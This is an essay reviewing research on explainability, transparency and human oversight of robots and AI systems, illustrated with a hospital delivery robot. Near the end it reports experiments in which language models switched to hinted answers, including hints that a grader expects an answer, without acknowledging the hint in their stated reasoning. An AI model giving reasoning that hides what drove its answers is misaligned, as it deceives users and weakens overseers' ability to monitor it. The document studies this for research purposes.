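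Hospital staff may also need to know in advance what happens after they press the stop button. A robot that stops in a doorway could block an escape route, and one that is lifting a patient might have to lower the patient before stopping. A short training session can cover this without explaining how the robot makes decisions.

A stop button gives people very little control, and European law requires more than that for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a worker whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. She is "in the loop", but she has too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

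### Correcting a robot while it acts

A porter can correct a robot by taking over the controls or by changing its instructions. If he takes over to steer it round a trolley, he needs to see where it is heading, but he doesn't need to know why. If he changes its instructions and lets it work out the rest, he needs to know which instruction is causing the problem.

Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, give an example of the second way. A software agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints. The operator has information about the mission that the agent lacks, and tells it to ignore one of the constraints. Without the report, she might never have realised that an unimportant constraint was making the plan worse.

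Suppose the hospital robot takes a detour because its schedule reserves the lift for surgical patients until three o'clock, but the porter knows that the surgeons finished early. If the screen gives the reason for the detour, he can release the lift. Otherwise he sees only a slow robot and doesn't know there is anything to correct. He might find the cause by trial and error, but a true explanation is almost necessary for this kind of correction.

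Few experiments test correction directly, because most ask people to accept or reject a recommendation. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) did test it in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, using a task in which the situation keeps changing while the operator works, as it does for someone supervising a moving robot. They found that people and AI performed better together when the operators received an explanation of the AI's weaknesses.

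### The situation-awareness model

Someone who supervises several robots can't study each one's reasoning, so designers have to choose what to display. Chen and colleagues base their model of agent transparency on situation awareness, a concept from research on operators such as pilots. In that research, an operator has to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these three tasks.

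| Level | What the agent shows | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Taking insulin to ward 3 by the east corridor" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | "Avoiding the lift, which surgical patients need until 3 pm" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is | "Arrival expected at 2.50 pm, but sunlight may force a return to the pharmacy" |

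The levels are independent, so a display can include the third without the second. For example, a nurse planning her round may want to know the arrival time but have no interest in the lift. Only the second level gives reasons, which is what most frameworks mean by explainability. An experiment that finds a benefit from the third level therefore supports telling people what to expect, but not necessarily telling them why.

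In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who used a computer to command a team of different unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, each with a different display. The first display showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its projections and uncertainty.

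The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Operators performed better and trusted the agent more with each increase in transparency. They didn't take longer to respond, and their workload didn't increase. According to Chen and colleagues, operators with the fullest display were the best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

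The third display added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a later version. Operators again did best when they saw everything, including the uncertainty, but this time they took longer to respond. Selkowitz and colleagues got a different result with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for soldiers. People who also saw the mule's projections understood its reasoning and predicted its actions better than people who saw only its reasoning. Adding its uncertainty gave no further benefit. Projections look useful in all three experiments, but the value of showing uncertainty probably depends on whether people can act on it. Mercado's operators could choose another plan, whereas the people with the mule were mostly watching for threats.

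### Deciding when to rely on a robot

The operators in Mercado's experiment were deciding when to rely on the agent. They could over-rely on it by following it when it was wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it was right. Like Jacovi and Miller, Sanneman and Shah argue in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) that a robot's explanations should calibrate people's trust and not simply increase it.

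They recommend that a robot provide information about three things, which they take from earlier work by Lee and See:

- its purpose, such as lifting parts of up to 10 kg, with the warning that it can't sense people in its workspace
- its process, such as moving objects according to a fixed schedule
- its performance, such as placing 90% of objects correctly

A robot's performance includes how well it explains itself. A robot might recognise objects accurately but be poor at identifying what influenced its judgement, and users should know how well it does each.

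Sanneman and Shah also distinguish global trust in a robot from local trust in its performance of a particular function or in a particular situation. Suppose the hospital robot completes 90 of every 100 deliveries, and 8 of its 10 failures occur among the 20 deliveries it makes on sunny afternoons. It therefore succeeds 60% of the time on sunny afternoons and 97.5% of the time otherwise. A nurse who knows only the overall figure will trust it far too much on sunny afternoons and slightly too little the rest of the time. An explanation that mentions the glare would help her separate the two cases, but so would a table of success rates by weather. Explanations can therefore help people decide when to rely on a robot, but other information can sometimes take their place.

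An explanation can also fail to help when it contains too much information. Chen and colleagues describe two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy of simulated robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third also saw how old the information was, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

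In the first experiment, people knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw only the reason were less complacent and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, and they didn't report a higher workload. Adding the time of the report cancelled the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that people found the time ambiguous, and it is hard to know whether fog reported an hour ago is still there. In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer gave a clear benefit. They seemed to harm the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

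In the first experiment, people given no reason or too much detail reported more trust in RoboLeader than people given only the reason, even though they made worse decisions. In Mercado's experiment, trust and good decisions increased together. Researchers therefore can't tell from a rise in trust alone whether an explanation has worked. Sanneman and Shah recommend measuring trust with a questionnaire, recording what people do, and comparing both with the robot's real abilities.

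### Following a faulty robot

People can trust a robot too much even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, for some volunteers the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, now lit up and waving white arms, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the door the volunteers had come in through, which had exit signs.

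All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Further tests brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them college students. In one test, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told people it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

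The robot never explained itself, so the study can't show what effect a good explanation would have had. But some volunteers heard that the robot had broken down, and they didn't use this simple, relevant information. The researchers suspect that, under time pressure, the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure. The volunteers may also have assumed that somebody had repaired it, or that a university wouldn't lead them into a real fire.

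The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The second option seems more realistic, and the robot would have to signal the malfunction during the emergency. A guide robot that has lost its position could switch off its arms and display "Follow the exit signs", which would help someone in a smoky corridor more than an explanation of its navigation software.

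### Robots that explain what they are doing

More recent experiments have tested explanations from robots directly. For *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues showed 92 people videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing an unfamiliar version of noughts and crosses. Both robots used the same software to choose their moves, so they were equally good. In two groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. In a control group, neither robot explained its moves.

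People rated the explaining robots as more human-like than their silent opponents, with average scores of 12.4 and 11.0. The explanations didn't make a robot seem more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. People also found the explaining robots livelier than the silent blue robots, though the difference from the silent red ones wasn't statistically significant. The robots' colours and voices seem to have mattered too.

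The robots' explanations came from a separate program that applied 12 hand-written rules to the board and the chosen move. "I have blocked my opponent here" was a good reason for the move, but the neural network might have chosen it for a different reason. In the ISO vocabulary, these explanations were justifications. Since both robots played equally well, it is reassuring that the explanations didn't raise ratings of competence. But people who find a robot more human-like may expect it to have human abilities, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

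In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if they had received an explanation. A single rating taken just after the refusal would have missed this effect. The recovery is good if the robot had a sound reason to refuse, but the same explanation from a robot with faulty priorities would presumably restore trust it didn't deserve.

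Studies of navigation explainability often rely on satisfaction ratings. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between people's trust in an assistive robot and their satisfaction with its explanations, whichever kind of explanation they received. People who already trust a robot may be easier to satisfy, so the correlation doesn't establish that satisfying explanations produce trust. Neither rating measures whether people relied on the robot at the right times.

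### Explanations alongside AI advice

Researchers have done many more experiments on software that gives advice, usually by asking people to classify images or cases. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues found only nine articles suitable for a meta-analysis, which combines earlier results statistically. In that analysis, adding explanations to AI advice had a small effect that might have been due to chance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles.

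Haag compared people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI (4,589 participants in total) and to people who had the advice alone (7,706 in total). The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 |
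| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05, not significant |
| The same, in studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had the advice alone (50% would mean no difference). Most of the benefit came from the advice. The better studies found less benefit from explanations, so even 0.09 may be too high. Results varied a good deal between studies, and some have been more positive, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024).

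Another way to judge a person and an AI system working together is to compare them with whichever would have done better alone. Suppose a nurse identifies 70% of infected wounds correctly, an AI system 90%, and the two together 85%. The system has helped the nurse, but the hospital would have got better results from the system alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, whether or not the AI's output came with an explanation.

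In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed those 74 studies and offered a reason. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

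When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (effect −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate favoured the combination by 0.3, though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check them against results.

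This account is plausible, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. The −0.31 also doesn't show that explanations made people worse, because it compares people with explanations to either the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better. Haag instead compares people with explanations to people without them.

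A nurse who works with the delivery robot sees whether the medicine arrives, so after a few weeks she could probably tell whether the robot's messages were useful. She gets no such practice with rare dangers. If the robot can't recognise a person lying on the floor, she may first find out through an accident, so somebody has to tell her in advance.

### Whether better explanations correct misplaced trust

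This evidence could mean that explanations tend to increase misplaced trust. People may take an explanation as a sign that a system is reliable and stop checking it, as the people with the most detailed reports from RoboLeader seem to have done. False explanations do further harm. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) paired correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. People and AI performed worse together, and people picked up faulty reasoning that still affected them after they stopped working with the AI. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study with 136 participants, also found that imperfect explanations affected how people relied on AI and how well they performed with it.

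The hospital robot's message "Corridor too busy" carries the same risk. Mazzola and colleagues warn of this risk in robots that generate their explanations with language models.

The more hopeful interpretation is that the explanations researchers have tested were inadequate. On this view, people would rely on robots more appropriately if explanations came at the right time, revealed uncertainty or were contrastive, giving the reason the robot did one thing and not another. The evidence for these improvements is uneven.

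The evidence is strongest for showing people a system's limits. Operators in Mercado's study rejected more of the agent's mistakes when they could see its projections and uncertainty, and Rieger's finding on AI weaknesses also supports this approach. Showing uncertainty doesn't always add anything, though, as in the case of the robotic mule.

Timing clearly matters in some cases, since a warning is useless after a collision, but there is no general rule for when to give an explanation. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) compared showing AI advice together with the faces and showing it separately, and concluded that the best design depends on context. Their experiment was about advice, so it gives only indirect guidance on explanations.

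Contrastive explanations have the weakest support. The closest type in Haag's analysis is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Its effect was −0.02, compared with 0.11 for explanations that identified the most important features and 0.07 for those that gave similar examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. Haag also counted answers to "why not?" questions among the feature explanations, so the analysis doesn't isolate contrastive explanations. In addition, the tasks involved classification, where people had little use for hypothetical changes. A nurse who asks why the robot went back instead of waiting may have more use for the answer. If she learns that its rules don't allow it to wait when it can't see the floor, she can ask the maker to add that option.

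Some displays have therefore helped people in laboratories when they had time to read them, but this doesn't justify expecting explanations in general to prevent overtrust. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that this research largely overlooks realistic decision-making. The evacuation study shows how much realism can matter. People in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, but people in the evacuation study followed one when there was smoke in the corridor.

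### Answering for what a robot did

Someone can be made to pay for an accident without any explanation of the robot's decision. Under strict liability, for example, a court may need to establish little more than who caused the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge and intention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked this kind of control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Their account of meaningful human control sets two necessary conditions. They developed it for the debate on autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to self-driving cars and mention healthcare robots.

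The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would have to change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, much as the horse-recognition system relied on a copyright tag. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the animal.

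The hospital robot turns back at the same level of glare whether it is carrying insulin or blankets, and it alerts nobody in either case. If urgency is a relevant reason, the robot fails to track it, even though turning back is safe each time. The condition does not specify whose reasons count. A nurse might want the robot to call her at once, while a manager might prefer fewer interruptions, and both are human reasons.

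A robot could meet the tracking condition without explaining anything, because the condition is about how the robot behaves. But its behaviour must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which requires evidence. Tests can supply some of that evidence, and an explanation helps testers choose what to test. They would be unlikely to try photos of huskies in the snow unless they suspected that the snow mattered. Changing the robot's surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a car under control if it can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, hospital staff could fit blinds once they knew about the glare.

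The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

For a robot to be under meaningful control, the same person must understand its limits and accept responsibility for what it does. Suppose a hospital robot's engineers know that glare can cause problems but assume that the hospital will deal with it. The hospital's logistics manager accepts responsibility for deliveries but believes that the robot can cope with any well-lit corridor. The engineers meet only the first requirement and the manager meets only the second, so there is a responsibility gap and nobody has meaningful control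 of the robot.

Tracing requires explanation, while the stop button doesn't, because the manager can't answer for limits that nobody has made clear to her. She needs a general understanding of the robot before she puts it to work, which could come from training, a manual or a demonstration on a sunny afternoon, but she doesn't need a reason for every turn it makes. The hospital may later use a log to establish that glare caused the delay, and learn from it, but the log can't show that anyone understood the risk beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

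A robot's use can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander is culpable because the attack is under meaningful human control. A manager who fully understood the glare and still sent insulin by robot on sunny afternoons to save a porter's wages would be culpable for the same reason.

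## Whether a system must be explainable to be trustworthy

The frameworks that Kowald and colleagues reviewed share four principles, including explicability as EU guidance uses the term. That overlap doesn't establish that a system has to be explainable before people can reasonably trust it. Some philosophers think trust requires only a good enough record of performance.

Definitions can't settle the matter. Mazzola and colleagues define "justified trust" in a robot so that the robot must communicate enough for people to understand its behaviour, which makes explanation necessary from the start. On the account by Jacovi and colleagues, a system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping its "contract", and a robot could do that for reasons nobody knows. The argument for explainability is therefore best understood as an argument about evidence, with three premises:

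1. People are warranted in trusting a system only if they have evidence that it acts for acceptable reasons, as well as evidence that it performs well.
2. Testing and certification can't supply the evidence about reasons by themselves.
3. The explanations available today do supply it.

If all three are true, an unexplainable system might still be trustworthy, but nobody could know that it was. If explanations don't supply the evidence, requiring them gives people a false sense of security.

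### Right answers for bad reasons

A system can get the right answer for a bad reason. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move might be the best one, but people shouldn't rely on his advice for the next move.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved them. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

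Someone who thinks performance is enough can fairly answer that the model predicted deaths under existing care, as it was built to do, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different task on which nobody had tested it. But somebody has to notice that the tasks are different. The researchers noticed because the model was a set of rules they could read.

### The view that reliability is enough

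Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes and argues against the view that a reliable system can be trustworthy without being explainable. The most developed version of this view is Durán and Jongsma's "computational reliabilism", which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them. On this account, a doctor could trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system.

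Durán and Jongsma mean more by reliability than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces wouldn't count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. This concedes part of the premise about reasons, since it rejects a system for what it relies on. The rule is easy to apply when a face is the only input. It is harder to apply to a camera image of a hospital corridor, which contains people, gowns, signs and floor, because a list of inputs won't show which of them the network uses.

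In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI with medicines that work by unknown mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. As Buijsman reports, London concludes that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted where people know little about the underlying causes. If, for example, an opaque system detects 95 of every 100 infected wounds and an interpretable one detects 90, a hospital that chooses the interpretable system misses five more infections in every 100.

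Critics of interpretability have called the preference for interpretable systems over more accurate opaque ones a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may share this preference. An opaque system's extra accuracy helps nobody if clinicians don't use it.

London's comparison is a good argument against requiring an explanation of every mechanism, but a weaker one against requiring reasons for a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still tell a patient why she prescribed it, by pointing to the diagnosis, the trials and the failure of another drug. The patient can dispute any of these. If an opaque system chooses the drug, the doctor and patient may not know what to dispute.

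Defenders of opaque systems also point out that human judgement is opaque. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, notes that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet it can be rational to trust those scientists. Buijsman answers that people's explanations, though imperfect, let others judge whether to agree. He suspects that people wouldn't bother to explain themselves if it didn't improve decisions. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture about human practices and doesn't show that a machine's explanations would also improve decisions.

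Buijsman mainly objects that people can still make bad decisions when they use an accurate system. In one experiment he cites, recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate assistant than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. But he accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite such effects, its outcomes give no reason to reject it.

### Robbins's objection to the principle

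Robbins agrees that some decisions need explanations, but thinks it is a mistake to require AI to be explicable. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she has none for suddenly starting to dance. The need for an explanation comes from the harm an action can do, so it would be odd to require "explicable children". He argues that people should likewise decide which decisions need explanations and not use opaque AI for them.

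Many uses would then need no explanation. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it can't cause harm, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. In a footnote he mentions a colleague's worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. If that happened, the software could lead to deaths, so the risk of a use depends partly on how people respond to the software.

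His strongest objection is a catch-22. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. A bank that knows it should consider income and debt, and ignore height and skin colour, could write those rules into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

This works fairly well for loans but less well for robots, because people can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how to program a machine to recognise them. Engineers know that a hospital robot should slow down for people and that gowns are irrelevant, but they can't write a rule that picks out a person from millions of pixels, so they use a neural network. An explanation that highlighted the gown would still show them that the network had learned the wrong thing.

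### What testing leaves out

Suppose a hospital tests a delivery robot, and it completes 3,000 deliveries without hitting anyone. If its true collision rate were 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the chance of no collisions would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, but only for deliveries like the ones in the test. The record is no evidence of how the robot will respond to a person lying on the floor if the test never included that situation.

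Developers can't list every condition in advance. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, so cars slowed down on the motorway. The mistake is easy to understand in hindsight, but it's hard to imagine a tester anticipating it.

A hospital can keep monitoring a robot by recording failures, retesting it after every software update and withdrawing it if it gets worse. This works for common and minor faults, but the first warning of a rare and dangerous one may be an injury.

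Testing can reveal some faults without any explanation of the system. Robbins describes software that identified cancerous moles better than dermatologists overall but did poorly on dark skin. Comparing error rates between groups is enough to find this fault. Krishnan, whose work Buijsman discusses, makes the same point about discrimination in general. Testing therefore supplies more of the evidence than the argument for explainability assumes, as long as someone knows which groups or conditions to compare.

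### The right to contest a decision

Even a system that is almost always right sometimes misjudges people. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is charged with. She compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex model in 2009 to identify poor performers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why.

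Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers three abilities:

- representing one's interests to the people who make the rules
- planning one's behaviour to meet the rules
- holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness

This interest can support a right only if it is weighty and under threat, and if explanations can protect it better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. She thinks it is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid.

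Evidence of wrongdoing is not always a substitute for an explanation, because people may not recognize what the evidence shows. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who was turned down for a series of service jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about. They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

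Vredenburgh limits the burden on institutions by asking for less than a full account of each decision. An institution has to state, at a high level, the rules that apply and why they are appropriate. It can still use a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. Robbins doubts that explanations help the people affected, since a loan applicant may not know whether her debts were high enough to justify a refusal. Vredenburgh answers that people should have access to experts free of charge.

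Other philosophers reject a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that it doesn't exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that what we have reason to want from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This would protect people as a group, but someone wrongly refused by a system would still need a way to get the decision corrected.

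Buijsman distinguishes between challenging a system's data and challenging its reasoning. A person can correct a wrong date of birth if she knows what data the system used, but to object to its reasoning she needs to know what the reasoning was. He concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, which doesn't always mean explaining the AI. At one health insurer, software automatically approves claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore ask an employee for the reasons, and nobody needs to explain an approval.

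### Faithfulness and how to test it

A simplified set of rules helps someone contest a decision only if the algorithm follows something close to those rules. An explanation therefore has to reflect the actual causes of the decision, and a plausible explanation may not do so. Some explanations are produced by approximating an opaque model, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that critics have dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations.

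Researchers usually can't observe the causes directly, so they change one factor and see what happens. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor when the change alters the decision and leaves it out otherwise. This gives four possible results:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation leaves it out |
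|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | Faithful | Omits a real influence |
| Changing the factor makes no difference | Credits something that made no difference | Faithful |

A tester can also use an explanation to choose what to test. *Position* (2026) describes altering the factors identified as decisive in a language model's reasoning, then checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied.

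Testing an explanation by changing the stated cause can give the wrong verdict when another cause would have led to the same decision. The hospital robot turned back because of glare, but the six people in the corridor would have been enough to make it turn back. If a tester removes the glare, the robot still turns back because of the people, so a true report of the glare looks false. If she removes only the people, it still turns back because of the glare. She can't tell the rationale from the justification, in ISO's terms, from the robot's behaviour that afternoon, and would have to look at the planning software or its log.

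Neural networks don't keep such a log, but researchers can intervene inside them. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses artificial tasks in which changing a reasoning step should lead to a known new answer. The experimenters take the network's internal activity for the changed step and copy it into the original run at the point where the model stated that step. If the answer switches to the predicted one, the model was using the step. Compared with this test, the usual method of editing the reasoning text overstated how much the models used their stated reasoning. The weaker of the two models also used its stated reasoning less as the tasks got harder, with the answer increasingly computed separately from the text.

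### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person reading it doesn't know whether her own decision is among those misdescribed. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

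Rudin also denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy, at least for data with meaningful categories such as age or income. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as the proprietary COMPAS software. According to Buijsman, several studies have looked for a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability and failed to find one. This weakens London's argument, because a hospital may not have to give up any accuracy to use an interpretable model. However, a good interpretable model may not exist for every task.

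Camera images are the hardest case for Rudin's proposal, because a short list of rules can't recognise a crouching nurse from pixels. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and can display the match. But a person who sees that the network matched one sleeve to another still has to guess whether the match was based on shape, colour or lighting.

Readable models can mislead people too. The pneumonia model's rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was easy to read, and a hurried manager might have taken it to mean that asthma protects patients. An interpretable model shows what it relies on, but it takes medical knowledge to see that patients with asthma died less often because of the treatment they received.

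Engineers building robots can most easily follow Rudin's advice in part, by writing planning rules that people can read and using a neural network only for perception. The robot can then accurately report which rule it followed, even if nobody can explain how the network works.

### How often language models mention what changed their answers

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers may treat this text as an explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, he counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged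 that the answer depended on the hint.

Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them:

7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 0.697, or 69.7%

In the other 3,115 cases, about three in ten, the hint apparently changed the answer but the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. Young also used a second classifier, which accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. With this classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%.

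| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
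| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude counted it as acknowledging reliance on the professor only about half the time. The overall figure also depends on the mix of hints. Claude's rate would be 63% if all five kinds counted equally.

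Individual models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to size. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so a buyer can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful explanations.

The hints were blunt and artificial, and Young suggests that their explicit wording may have raised the rates. He ran each question only once with each hint, so a few answers may have changed by chance. The test also plants only one influence at a time, so a model that mentions the hint may still misreport everything else. Young cites an earlier test by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

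Users often see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap, but he had told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without reasons isn't necessarily concealment. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

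*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) traced a hint's influence through a model's internal activity and found that the hint could change how the model framed its justification, and sometimes its answer.

### Robots whose explanations a language model writes

These experiments used exam questions, so the percentages don't apply to robots, but the same problem occurs in robots in two forms. In some robots, a language model describes a decision that other software made. If the model has no access to that software's log, its description is only a guess, as "Corridor too busy" was.

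Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that interprets the camera image and the instruction, writes out its reasoning and produces the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it decides. When people evaluated a leading model for self-driving cars, better reasoning didn't consistently go with better driving. A passenger who reads a sensible account of the traffic therefore can't infer that the car will act sensibly.

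The physical outcome of a robot's movements may also differ from its written plan, as *Do What You Say* (2025) describes. For example, the robot might write "move the cup to the left" and then knock the cup over.

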